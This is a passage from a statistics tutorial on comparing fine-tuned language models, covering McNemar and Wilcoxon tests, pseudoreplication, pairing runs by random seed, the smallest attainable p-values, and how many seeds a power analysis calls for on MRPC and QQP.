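The exact versions of the two tests also agree. W− is r times the number of negative signs, and that number has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses. The exact McNemar's test uses this distribution too. A permutation test that flips the signs of the item differences gives the same p-value if it covers every pattern of signs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers both this permutation test and McNemar's test. It computes McNemar's test exactly below 25 discordant items and uses an approximation with a continuity correction above that.

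The equality holds only if the Wilcoxon calculation includes the correction for ties. Without it, the variance is the textbook n(n+1)(2n+1)/24, with n = b + c, and z shrinks by the factor

√(3(n+1) / (2(2n+1))),

which approaches √(3/4) = 0.866 as n grows. The statistic is then about 13% too small, and a test at a nominal level of 0.05 really works at about 0.024. Demšar prints the uncorrected formula, which does little harm with 14 data sets and few ties. Saha Roy, Wallace and Aslam (2024), in *Don't Pay Attention, PLANT It*, print it too, for a test on the scores of individual documents, where ties are common. SciPy and R both apply the correction, so this mistake mostly affects people who calculate z by hand.

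Demšar's treatment of zeros causes a larger error if someone applies it to test items, because n then includes all the items on which the two models agree. In the first pair of runs in the MRPC example, the variant got five more items right than the baseline. Suppose the two models disagree on 29 items, and the variant gets 17 of them right and the baseline 12.

| Calculation on the same 408 items | z | Two-sided p-value |
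|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test, or Wilcoxon with the tie correction | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Wilcoxon without the tie correction | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Wilcoxon without the correction, zeros split evenly | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Either test, exact | – | 0.46 |

For right-or-wrong scores, the Wilcoxon test has no advantage over McNemar's test, which gives the same answer and has fewer ways to go wrong. With only 408 items, though, McNemar's test too may lack the power to detect a small gain.

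Both tests also assume that the items are independent. Dror and colleagues say this is rarely true in language processing, because test sentences often come from the same article or author, and they leave the problem open. In QQP, many questions appear in more than one pair. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, measured the effect of such links. Its 1,200 comparisons come in 200 groups of six that share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider, so the 1,200 comparisons carried about as much information as 740 to 970 independent ones. The ranking of the models did not change. Researchers using QQP could likewise resample groups of pairs linked by a shared question.

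### What an item-level test leaves out

Even a perfect item-level test compares only two trained models and does not tell us whether one training recipe is better than the other. In the MRPC example, the variant gets five more answers right with the first seed and three fewer with the last. A researcher who had trained only one pair of models could have reported either result.

The difference between the two questions becomes serious on a large test set. Zhou and colleagues' agreement rate of 96% implies that two runs of the same recipe on QQP disagree about some 1,600 validation items. With that many disagreements, the difference between the runs is significant at 0.05 under McNemar's test once b and c differ by about 79 items, or 0.2 points of accuracy. If seed noise alone gives the accuracy gap between two such runs a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about one comparison in three would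 be significant even though the recipe is the same. In these cases one of the two models really is better, so the test is not wrong, but the next seed could easily reverse the order.

Some researchers average each item's score over several seeds before they run the test. Boytsov, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *InPars-Light*, trained each of their search-ranking models with three seeds. For every query, they averaged each model's three scores, then compared the models' averages with a paired t-test. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes a similar procedure with a bootstrap, which redraws the test examples 1,000 times and averages over the seeds each time.

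With eight seeds per recipe on MRPC, an item's score would be the share of the eight runs that got it right, and the differences between recipes would come in steps of one eighth. Because these differences vary in size, the Wilcoxon test no longer reduces to McNemar's, but its result can also disagree with the difference in mean accuracy. Suppose that on four items all eight variant runs are right and all eight baseline runs are wrong, and that on 20 other items the variant has one fewer correct run than the baseline. The variant's mean accuracy is higher by 4 − 20/8 = 1.5 items, the same 0.37 points as in the opening case. But the 20 small losses share an average rank of 10.5 and the four large gains share a rank of 22.5, so W− = 210 and W+ = 90. The test therefore favours the baseline, with a p-value of about 0.065. A paired t-test or a permutation test on the item averages avoids this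 problem, because both use the mean difference.

Averaging scores over seeds reduces seed noise, but the test still measures only the uncertainty from variation between items, as if no other runs were possible. This can mislead, as one of Boytsov and colleagues' own comparisons shows. They tried an extra stage of pretraining on a model called DeBERTa, and one of its three runs failed to converge properly. On 50 queries about COVID-19, the average ranking score was 0.695 with the extra stage and 0.818 without it, a significant difference. When they compared only the best run of each kind, the scores were 0.826 and 0.831, and the difference was not significant.

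A failed run lowers the average on most queries at once, so a test over queries cannot distinguish it from a consistent effect of the change. Comparing only the best runs doesn't solve this, because the extra stage may make failures more likely. Checking this would have required more seeds.

### Seeds as pairs

A claim that one training recipe works better than another applies to future runs, so the sample has to consist of runs. Each seed gives one difference in accuracy, so the number of pairs is the number of seeds, whether the validation set has 408 items or 40,430.

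Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) state this rule in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning with random rewards and scored them on 200 questions. "Training seeds are the units of replication," they write, adding that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds. They pair runs that share a seed and test the differences by flipping their signs, under the same assumptions as the Wilcoxon test.

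Their study also included many checkpoints, saved at different stages of the models' original pretraining, and the same seeds recur across them. To compare two stages, Mao and colleagues first average over the checkpoints within each stage and seed, which leaves one number per seed at each stage. Any measurements taken at a finer level than the claim can be averaged in the same way before testing.

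Unlike the item-level test, the seed-level test covers new seeds but not new items, because every run in the MRPC example uses the same 408 items. In an early part of Mao and colleagues' study, the seed also selected the evaluation questions, so the differences between seeds contained item noise as well as seed noise. They kept those results separate from the later ones, in which every run used the same questions.

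### False replication

Pseudoreplication means treating related measurements as independent pairs. It makes p-values too small because the test counts repeated information as agreement between separate experiments.

The simplest case is scoring the same run twice. Suppose the researcher scores each of her 16 models at its last two checkpoints, and each model gets the same number of items right both times. Each of her eight original differences now appears twice, giving her 16. The extra scores add almost no new information, but SciPy's default p-value falls from 0.172 to 0.040.

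*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules for classifiers, includes a deliberate example of this mistake. The original plan for one comparison was to pair scores by data set, experimental condition, seed and method of selecting the final model, giving 90 pairs. But applying two selection methods to one run only measures that run twice, and by the paper's estimate, 90 overstates the effective sample size about tenfold. The paper still prints the Wilcoxon results, under a caption that includes the words "This table is not evidence".

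Results from the same test questions can also be mistaken for independent replicates. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) compares methods using results from several checkpoints on the same questions, and warns that treating these results as independent would inflate significance. Its bootstrap therefore draws one sequence of questions and uses it for every checkpoint.

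#### Bootstrap resamples

Some metrics, such as F1, give only one value for a whole test set, so there are no per-item scores to pair. Saha Roy and colleagues describe getting more values through cross-validation or by scoring both models on bootstrap resamples of the test set. They then apply the Wilcoxon test to the paired scores.

A researcher can draw as many resamples as she likes, and they vary around the difference she observed, not around zero, so almost any difference becomes significant with enough of them. In the example with 17 and 12 discordant items, the resampled gains would average five items with a standard deviation of about 5.4, and roughly four in five would favour the variant. With 100 resamples, the Wilcoxon p-value would typically be far below one in a million, while the exact McNemar's test on the same answers gives 0.46.

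Saha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the resamples are not strictly independent, and in such cases they rely mainly on a bootstrap confidence interval. They mark a gain as significant only if that interval also excludes zero, which reduces the risk of false positives. The interval is a sound use of the same resamples because drawing more of them makes it more stable but not narrower.

#### Cross-validation folds

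In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into ten parts and trains ten times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. Any two training sets therefore share eight ninths of their items, so the folds are not independent replicates, although Saha Roy and colleagues call them that. Training items that happen to suit one recipe help it in nearly every fold.

According to Demšar's review, Dietterich found in 1998 that the usual paired t-test over folds underestimates the variance and gives too many false alarms, and he proposed five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation instead. Nadeau and Bengio later proposed a corrected t-test that increases the variance to allow for the overlap in training data. The Wilcoxon test has no such correction, and with only five folds a two-sided test cannot reach p = 0.05. Dror and colleagues suggest testing each fold separately,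 then using a method for dependent data sets to count how many folds show an effect, though they consider the question unsettled.

Runs with different seeds on MRPC's standard split share all of their training data, but they are independent once that training set is fixed, and a seed-level result is a claim about that training set. Researchers usually use cross-validation to support a claim about other training sets, and for that purpose the overlap between the folds' training sets matters.

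#### Seeds pooled across MRPC and QQP

A researcher with eight seeds on each of MRPC and QQP could put all 16 differences into one test. This does not cause extra false positives if the change has no effect on either data set and the runs are independent. But the result is harder to interpret, because differences on MRPC are usually larger than those on QQP, so they get the highest ranks and count more toward the result.

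Suppose the MRPC differences are those of the running example, and on QQP the variant loses with all eight seeds, by eight different amounts between 0.05 and 0.2 points. On QQP alone this is strong evidence of harm, with a two-sided p-value of 2/256 = 0.008. But the smallest nonzero difference on MRPC is one item, or 0.245 points, so in the pooled test the eight QQP losses get ranks 1 to 8 and add only 36 to W−. The totals are W+ = 62.5 and W− = 57.5, slightly in the variant's favour, and SciPy's default p-value is 0.89. The larger, noisier MRPC differences hide the consistent loss on QQP, even though QQP has a hundred times as many items, whereas separate tests for the two benchmarks would have revealed it.

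## Pairing training runs by random seed

A seed-level test pairs each baseline run with a variant run, usually one trained with the same seed. The signed-rank test is valid with any pairing chosen before the scores are known, but sharing a seed may make the differences less noisy. If a seed happens to raise the scores of both recipes, subtracting one score from the other removes the shared increase.

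### What a shared seed fixes

A program gets its random numbers from a generator, a formula that turns a seed into a fixed sequence of numbers. Two training runs make the same random choices if they start from the same seed and take the numbers in the same order.

In fine-tuning, the seed sets the starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the training data, and which units of the network dropout switches off at each training step. The paired runs in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a study of training algorithms, share all three. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) notes that with LoRA, the seed also sets the starting values of one of the two matrices added to each adapted layer. If a LoRA variant is compared with a fully fine-tuned baseline, the baseline has no such matrix.

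The random choices should match within a pair but differ between pairs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible. A researcher who used one data order for all eight pairs would learn how the recipes compare under that order, but little about how they compare under others.

### When the match breaks

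Suppose the variant adds a small layer with 1,000 random starting weights, and the code draws them before it shuffles the training data. The variant's shuffle then starts 1,000 numbers further along the random number sequence, so the two runs use the data in unrelated orders despite their shared seed. Dropout in the new layer can also change the random numbers that the other layers receive at every step. A larger batch size can leave the order unchanged but groups the examples differently.

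The same problem occurs in simulation, where matching random draws between two scenarios is called common random numbers. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) simulated births and maternal deaths with and without a preventive treatment. Sharing a seed through one central generator produced correlated results in the two scenarios, but matching the individual draws produced a stronger correlation. The correlation was also higher when the treatment reached 10% of people than when it reached 90%. By analogy, a shared seed may help most when the variant differs little from the baseline.

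Using separate random number generators for different purposes prevents most mismatches between paired runs. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) used one generator for starting weights and another for data order and dropout. Its variant replaced the weights of five pretrained layers with random ones, which takes millions of extra draws, but the output layer still started from the same weights as in the baseline.

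Paired runs can also end up with different random numbers when a program trains several models in a row, because each run continues the random number sequence where the previous one stopped. The code described in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) therefore resets the seed at the start of every fine-tuning run. A researcher can check a pair by saving and comparing the output layer's starting weights and the first few batches from both runs.

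A broken match does not invalidate the test. It only means that the two runs share less luck.

### When the same seed gives different results

Two runs of the same recipe with the same seed can still end differently. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may add them in a different order each time. Because it rounds after each addition, the totals can differ in their last digits, and training can magnify the difference. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store. The finished network was substantially different, and this change produced about as much variation between runs as the other sources of randomness did.

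If such a small change can have that effect, any real change to the training recipe could too. Two runs with the same seed start the same way, but they may then diverge so much that chance affects their accuracies in largely unrelated ways.

*From Acting to Learning* (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B on simulated household tasks, and trained four of the models a second time with the same seed, training examples and physical graphics card. Each repeat produced different weights from the first run. Of the 64 test tasks, one model solved the same number as before, one solved three fewer (4.7 points), one solved one more (1.6 points) and one solved one fewer (1.6 points). Scoring probably didn't cause these changes, since two stored models from an earlier part of the study got identical results when scored again. Four repeats are too few to show the typical size of the effect, and accuracy on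 sentence pairs may change less because household tasks require several correct actions in a row.

*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) measured how much accuracy varies when the seed is fixed, using an image classifier trained 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy with one seed was 74% of that with different seeds. Since 0.74² is about 0.55, fixing the seed removed only about 45% of the variance, even though every run used the same training recipe.

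Runs that share a seed can also score differently when the hardware or software changes. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026) trained graph neural networks with the same ten seeds on a graphics card and again on a laptop with a newer software version. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76 for one type of network and between 0.44 and 0.47 for another. The hardware and software changed together, so their effects can't be separated, but the result is a good reason to run both halves of a pair on the same setup.

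Most training libraries have a deterministic mode, which is often slower but makes runs repeatable. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) checked for repeatability by training for one pass through the data with identical seeds on several machines.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) compares a baseline with an identical copy of itself, using the same seeds, and reports differences of exactly zero. Du offers this as a check on false positives, but in a fully repeatable setup the difference is always zero, so no test could report a gain. Comparing baseline runs that use different seeds would check for false positives.

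### How much a shared seed can help

Let X be the baseline's score with a given seed, Y the variant's, and d = Y − X. Then

Var(d) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

If both recipes have the same standard deviation σ across seeds, and their scores have correlation ρ, the covariance is ρσ² and the formula becomes

Var(d) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The table uses σ = 1 point, close to what Zhou and colleagues measured for RoBERTa-large on MRPC. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that n pairs with a shared seed are as precise as n/(1 − ρ) pairs without one, and the table's last column uses this result.

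| ρ | Variance of d | Standard deviation of d | Standard error of the mean, 8 pairs | Equivalent number of pairs without shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.41 points | 0.50 points | 8 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.18 points | 0.42 points | 11 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.77 points | 0.27 points | 27 |

If the scores of runs that share a seed have a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs about three fewer pairs of runs for the same precision than if the scores were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.7, each pair provides more than three times as much information as an uncorrelated pair. Even then, a gain of 0.37 points is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

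If ρ is zero, pairing has no benefit, though the test remains valid because the two scores in a pair are still exchangeable when the change has no effect. Pairing even has a small disadvantage, because eight pairs have only 256 sign patterns. The unpaired rank-sum test has 12,870 ways to divide 16 scores into two groups of eight, so it can reach lower p-values.

A negative ρ would make pairing harmful. At ρ = −0.3, the standard deviation of d rises to 1.61 points. ρ would be negative if seeds that gave one recipe higher accuracy tended to give the other lower accuracy, and there is no obvious reason to expect that in fine-tuning.

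### What is known about the correlation

No one seems to have published measurements of ρ between a baseline and a variant in language-model fine-tuning. Du assumes ρ is positive because both models do better on easy data splits and worse on hard ones. But Du uses the same test set for every seed, so the difficulty of the split can't make the two models' scores rise and fall together.

Sharma measured the correlation between paired runs, but in a simulated economy where a program learns tax policy with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the program's goal and the outcome measured. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few broad policies the program learns, and that adding a basic income only adjusts that policy. The closest parallel in fine-tuning is the difference between normal runs and failed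 ones.

The 625 BERT-large runs on MRPC by Dodge and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Because they crossed 25 sets of starting weights with 25 data orders, it is possible to see how much the scores vary when only one of these is fixed:

| Runs compared | Average standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| all runs | 6.1 points |
| runs with the same data order | 5.9 points |
| runs with the same starting weights | 5.8 points |

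Fixing the starting weights removes about 10% of the variance, since (5.8/6.1)² is about 0.90, and fixing the data order removes about 6%. If these were the only benefits of a shared seed, ρ would be below 0.2. A shared seed also preserves any effect specific to the combination of weights and order, which could raise ρ. But Dodge and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their data can't separate that effect from dropout and hardware noise.

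Failed runs inflate all three figures, so they are hard to apply to a more stable model. For BERT-large, ρ may depend mostly on whether a seed that fails under one recipe also fails under the other.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC 1,000 times each and found that seed noise can mean quite different things in two versions of the same model. BERT-base's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but Jordan estimated that this would fall to 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar sentence pairs. Most of the variation came from which test items a run happened to get right. Runs in the top 15% on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

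For BERT-large, the corresponding standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were worse than others. Pairing by seed therefore seems more promising for unstable models, where a bad start might hurt both recipes. With a stable model, pairing would help only if the two runs tended to get the same borderline items right.

A researcher can compute ρ from her own scores, but eight pairs give a very rough estimate. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate could easily fall between −0.7 and 0.7. It is safer to plan the experiment as if ρ were zero than to count on pairing to reduce the noise.

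### Are some seeds better than others?

Dodge and colleagues argue that some starting weights and data orders are consistently better than others. For weights and data orders separately, they tested whether the seeds with the best and worst averages differed in performance. On MRPC, the p-value was 0.000002 for starting weights and 0.0083 for data orders, both of which they consider significant.

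The seeds were chosen after the scores were known, which is a problem because even if all 25 seeds were equally good, one would have the highest average by chance and another the lowest. The gap between them would typically be about 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. The data-order result is therefore about what chance alone would produce.

The result for starting weights is much stronger. A cautious correction multiplies the p-value by 300, the number of ways to choose two seeds out of 25, and the result is 0.0006, still well below 0.05. One set of starting weights also ranked first on two tasks, second on MRPC and third on the remaining task. If the rankings were random, the chance that at least one seed would finish in the top three on all four tasks would be about 0.5%. This pattern was also noticed only afterwards, but it suggests that starting weights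 have some effect.

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds and found no seed that was generally better. They judged this only by eye, from a heatmap, and had one run per seed on each task. Dodge and colleagues had 25 runs for each set of starting weights on MRPC, so they could detect much smaller effects. The two results are compatible because good starting weights could give a real advantage that is too small to see in a single run. The same seed number can also produce different weights in another model or software library, so seeds that work well in one setup are unlikely to help in another.

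### Before the first run

The researcher should make these decisions before she sees any scores from the comparison:

1. Write down the list of seeds. For *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, the seeds were fixed before each experiment, and none were picked afterwards from a larger pool. If she runs twelve pairs and reports the best eight, the p-value no longer means anything.

2. Tune both recipes equally, with the same number of trials and equally wide ranges of settings, then freeze the settings. The tuning runs should use seeds that are not on the list. Tuning is itself partly a matter of luck. When Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the whole search 20 times for each of three tuning methods, the choice of settings caused about as much variance on average as the starting weights. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which compared shorter and longer pretraining, chose the best fine-tuning learning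 rate for each by averaging over runs, then made paired comparisons on five shared seeds.

3. Choose a rule for which checkpoint to score, such as the last one, and apply it to both recipes. If the rule is to take the best checkpoint, both recipes need the same number of evaluations. Dodge and colleagues found that checking the validation score ten times per pass through the data gave a higher best score than checking only at the end. A recipe with more checks would look better without being better.

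4. Run both halves of each pair on the same type of machine with the same software versions, and reset the seed before each run.

5. Keep every completed run, however low its score. The best of Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs shows how much selection can add. They recommend starting many runs and stopping the weak ones early. With enough computing time for 20 full MRPC runs, the best plan was to start 41 and continue only 11 of them after 30% of training. This is a good way to get one strong model, but it would spoil a paired test, because the surviving runs would be unusually good and many would have lost their partners. If a run crashes for a technical reason, she should repeat it with the same seed.

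## How many seeds the test needs

The researcher's eight pairs of MRPC runs gave a p-value of 0.172. With only four pairs, she could not have got below 0.05 even if the variant had won every time by ten points, because the smallest p-value the signed-rank test can give depends only on the number of pairs. Once there are enough pairs to make a p-value below 0.05 possible, the number of seeds she needs depends on the size of the gain and the seed noise. For a gain of half a point on MRPC, she needs about 60 seeds.

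### The smallest attainable p-value

The result is most extreme when all n nonzero differences have the same sign. Of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, one is all positive and one is all negative. A two-sided test counts both, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/2ⁿ. Differences of equal size don't change this minimum, because it depends only on the signs.

The last two columns of this table give the largest W− at which a gain is significant at 0.05, assuming no two differences have the same size.

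| Nonzero differences | Smallest two-sided p-value | Largest W−, two-sided test | Largest W−, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | never significant | never significant |
| 5 | 0.0625 | never significant | 0 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 13 | 17 |

With six pairs, even a tiny loss on one seed makes a two-sided result non-significant. With seven, the variant can lose once if that difference is the smallest or second smallest in absolute value. Eight pairs allow one loss with any of the three lowest ranks, or two losses with ranks 1 and 2. With ten pairs, the variant can lose on three seeds, for example with ranks 1, 2 and 5. The MRPC example has seven nonzero differences and a W− of 5.5, which is above the limit of 2.

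Printed tables of these limits follow two conventions. For six pairs in a two-sided test at 0.05, XYZ Homework's *Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test* gives 0, the largest value that is still significant. Durham University's *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test* gives 1, because the statistic must be less than the entry to reject the null hypothesis. A reader who took the Durham entry to mean "1 or less" would accept a statistic of 1 as significant, although its p-value is 4/64 = 0.0625.

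Tied pairs don't count towards n. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) compared algorithms on ten sets of test data. The p-value was 0.0020 when the new algorithm won on all ten, and 0.0039 when it won on nine and tied on one. A tie matters more in a six-pair experiment, because it leaves only five differences, which are too few for the p-value to reach 0.05.

With five pairs, the signed-rank test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. Some online advice recommends the test for samples of this size because its p-values are exact in small samples, but exactness does not remove that limit. GraphPad's help page *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value* describes the test as having "zero power" with five or fewer pairs. Four or five seeds are common. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* used four for each result, and *HyperAdapt* used five. The sign-flip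 test in Du's protocol, which is meant for budgets of only a few runs, has the same problem because it counts the same 2ⁿ patterns.

### When a one-sided test is legitimate

A one-sided test counts only one of the two extreme patterns, so its smallest possible p-value with n pairs is 1/2ⁿ. With five pairs that is 0.031, so five wins out of five are significant at the 0.05 level. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a one-sided p-value of 0.125 and a two-sided p-value of 0.250 for three paired seeds that all favoured the same method.

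A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher names the direction before she sees any scores and would make the same decision after a drop in accuracy as after no difference. Both conditions can hold if she only wants to know whether to adopt a more expensive recipe, because she would reject it in either case. The second fails if she would publish a surprising drop as a finding.

If a researcher switches from a two-sided to a one-sided test only after seeing five wins out of five, the false positive rate is 6.25%, not 3.1%.

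The code can also depart from the documented choice of a one-sided or two-sided test. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), a simulation study, had documented a one-sided test for its main comparison and two-sided tests for three families of models, but its script printed one-sided p-values for the families. The paper's corrected table replaces them with two-sided ones.

### Published results at the minimum

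Several papers from 2026 report p-values that were the lowest their tests could produce. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models at classifying 900 Reddit comments about false claims, using five-fold cross-validation. Fine-tuned RoBERTa beat the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on every fold, by an average of 0.123 in F1, but the two-sided p-value was 0.0625. Nine of the 17 comparisons had this p-value, with average differences ranging from 0.048 to 0.283. Lee and colleagues point out that no comparison could have reached 0.05 with five folds, however large the effect.

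They also ran a permutation test on the individual comments, and seven of the 17 differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. That test uses far more pairs, but its results generalize only to new comments, not to new training runs.

*EVAF* (Han, 2026) tested a way of writing selected experiences into a language model's weights. On one measure of recall, the small model GPT-2 scored 54% on average with the method and 1% without it. The standard deviation over four seeds was 44 points, and Han reports the difference as not significant. With only four pairs, a signed-rank test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the difference.

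Ten seeds bring the smallest possible p-value well below 0.05, but comparisons with very different margins can all produce that same value. Erden (2026), in *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, compared an image classifier with ten alternatives over ten paired seeds. The classifier beat six of them on every seed, by average margins of 6.5 to 54.7 points, and all six p-values were 0.0020. Erden notes that the test cannot separate "clearly better" from "overwhelmingly better" at this sample size. Erden makes no claims of significance for two other experiments, which used five seeds and two seeds.

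da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GRAPHNETZ*, a benchmarking tool for graph neural networks, ran both the signed-rank test and the paired t-test on 18 comparisons with ten seeds. The tests agreed on which ten were significant. All ten Wilcoxon p-values were 0.0117, the minimum of 0.00195 multiplied by six to correct for the six comparisons on each data set. The corrected t-test p-values for the same ten ranged from 0.0000007 to 0.0005. With five seeds, the corrected Wilcoxon minimum would have been 0.375. Yet da Costa and Modenesi recommend the signed-rank test as the "small-sample-friendly default", which their own figures contradict.

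### Seed noise in a RoBERTa-large study

A test's chance of detecting a real gain depends on how much the scores vary between seeds. Zhou and colleagues' study of RoBERTa-large is a convenient source on this variation for MRPC and QQP. The March 2025 preprint used five seeds, while the published version from December 2025, which lists Nghia Bui as first author, used ten.

| | Preprint, 5 seeds | Published version, 10 seeds |
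|---|---|---|
| MRPC, mean accuracy | 90.34% | 90.34% |
| MRPC, "variance" as printed | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| MRPC, usual standard deviation | 1.04 points | 0.94 points |
| QQP, mean accuracy | 92.02% | 92.00% |
| QQP, "variance" as printed | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| QQP, usual standard deviation | 0.078 points | 0.063 points |
| MRPC, items that both of two runs get right | 52.33% | 86.79% |

The quantity Zhou and colleagues call variance is a standard deviation, because their formula takes a square root. The formula also divides by the number of seeds, S, instead of the usual S − 1, so it slightly underestimates the spread across future runs. Multiplying by √(S/(S − 1)) corrects this and gives the "usual standard deviation" in the table.

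The label matters most for QQP. If 0.06 were a true variance, the standard deviation would be 0.24 points, about four times as large. The agreement between runs suggests that the formula is right and the label is wrong. In the published version, two QQP runs disagree on 4.43% of items, or about 1,790. If either run were equally likely to be right on each of those items, independently of the others, the difference in the number of correct answers would have a variance of 1,790. Each run would contribute half of that, giving a standard deviation of about 30 items, or 0.074 points. This is much closer to the 0.063 in the table than to 0.24.

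The preprint's figure of 52.33% for the share of items that two runs both get right cannot be correct. If each run gets 9.66% of the items wrong on average, then two runs together miss at most 19.32%, so both must be right on at least 80.68%. The published figure of 86.79% passes a stricter check. Exactly one run is right wherever two disagree, so the share that both get right equals the mean accuracy minus half the disagreement rate, or 90.34 − 7.11/2 = 86.79.

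Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that five to ten seeds are enough to estimate the variance. That is optimistic for planning an experiment. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.94 points estimated from ten runs has a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.71 points.

### Power with a given number of pairs

Let Δ be the true gain and σ_d the standard deviation of the paired differences. If the two runs in a pair are uncorrelated and equally noisy, σ_d is √2 times the standard deviation of a single run's score. With the published figures, that gives a σ_d of 1.33 points on MRPC and 0.089 points on QQP.

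The power of a test with six pairs is easy to work out, because the variant has to win all six. If the differences are normally distributed, it wins each one with probability Φ(Δ/σ_d), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The power to detect a gain is therefore

Φ(Δ/σ_d)⁶.

For a true gain of 0.5 points on MRPC, Δ/σ_d is 0.377, so the variant has a 64.7% chance of winning each pair and a 0.647⁶ = 7.3% chance of winning all six. For a true gain of 0.1 points on QQP, those chances are 86.8% and 0.868⁶ = 43%. With the preprint's noisier figures, the chances of winning all six would have been 6% on MRPC and 30% on QQP.

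With more pairs, the calculation must also include patterns in which the variant loses on a few seeds by small amounts. The power values in the table are exact for six and eight pairs under these assumptions, apart from rounding, and approximate for ten and 20. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gain that the design detects with 80% power.

| Pairs | Power, MRPC gain of 0.5 points | Power, MRPC gain of 1 point | Power, QQP gain of 0.1 points | Minimum detectable effect, MRPC | Minimum detectable effect, QQP |
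|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7% | 22% | 43% | 2.4 points | 0.16 points |
| 8 | 12% | 39% | 71% | 1.7 points | 0.11 points |
| 10 | 18% | 55% | 86% | 1.4 points | 0.09 points |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | over 99% | 0.9 points | 0.06 points |

With eight pairs, the test would miss a real half-point gain on MRPC about seven times out of eight. It would almost never miss one on QQP, because half a point there is more than five times the standard deviation of a paired difference.

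The power for six pairs on MRPC is about 5% rather than 7%, because scores change in whole items and the two scores in a pair can tie. With a mean difference of about two items and a standard deviation of 5.4 items, roughly one pair in 15 would tie. About a third of six-pair experiments would then contain at least one tie and could not reach significance.

Low power with five seeds is a problem for other rank tests too. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a method with four baselines using the unpaired rank-sum (Mann–Whitney) test. In one noisy environment, the test found no significant difference with five seeds, but with fifteen the method differed significantly from every baseline. To see why, the paper simulated experiments by resampling the scores from the original five seeds and making the baselines' results 1.5 times worse. The test detected this difference 33% of the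 time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

### Seeds needed for 80% power

The number of pairs needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at 0.05 is approximately

n ≈ 8.2 (σ_d/Δ)² + 2.

The 8.2 is (1.96 + 0.84)² × π/3. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the desired power, and the π/3 from the small loss of efficiency in using ranks when the differences are normally distributed. The 2 is a small-sample correction. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed.

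A positive correlation ρ between paired runs reduces the number of seeds needed. The seed counts for the smallest samples come from direct calculation because the formula is less accurate there.

| True gain | Pairs if ρ = 0 | Pairs if ρ = 0.3 | Pairs if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, 0.37 points | 110 | 77 | 34 |
| MRPC, 0.5 points | 60 | 43 | 20 |
| MRPC, 1 point | 17 | 13 | 7 |
| QQP, 0.1 points | 10 | 7 | 6 |

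Nobody seems to have measured ρ for fine-tuning, so the first column is the safest guide, though its numbers are also uncertain. It lists 60 pairs for a half-point gain, but given the confidence interval for MRPC's seed noise, the number needed could be anywhere from about 30 to 200. With the preprint's standard deviation, the estimate is just over 70.

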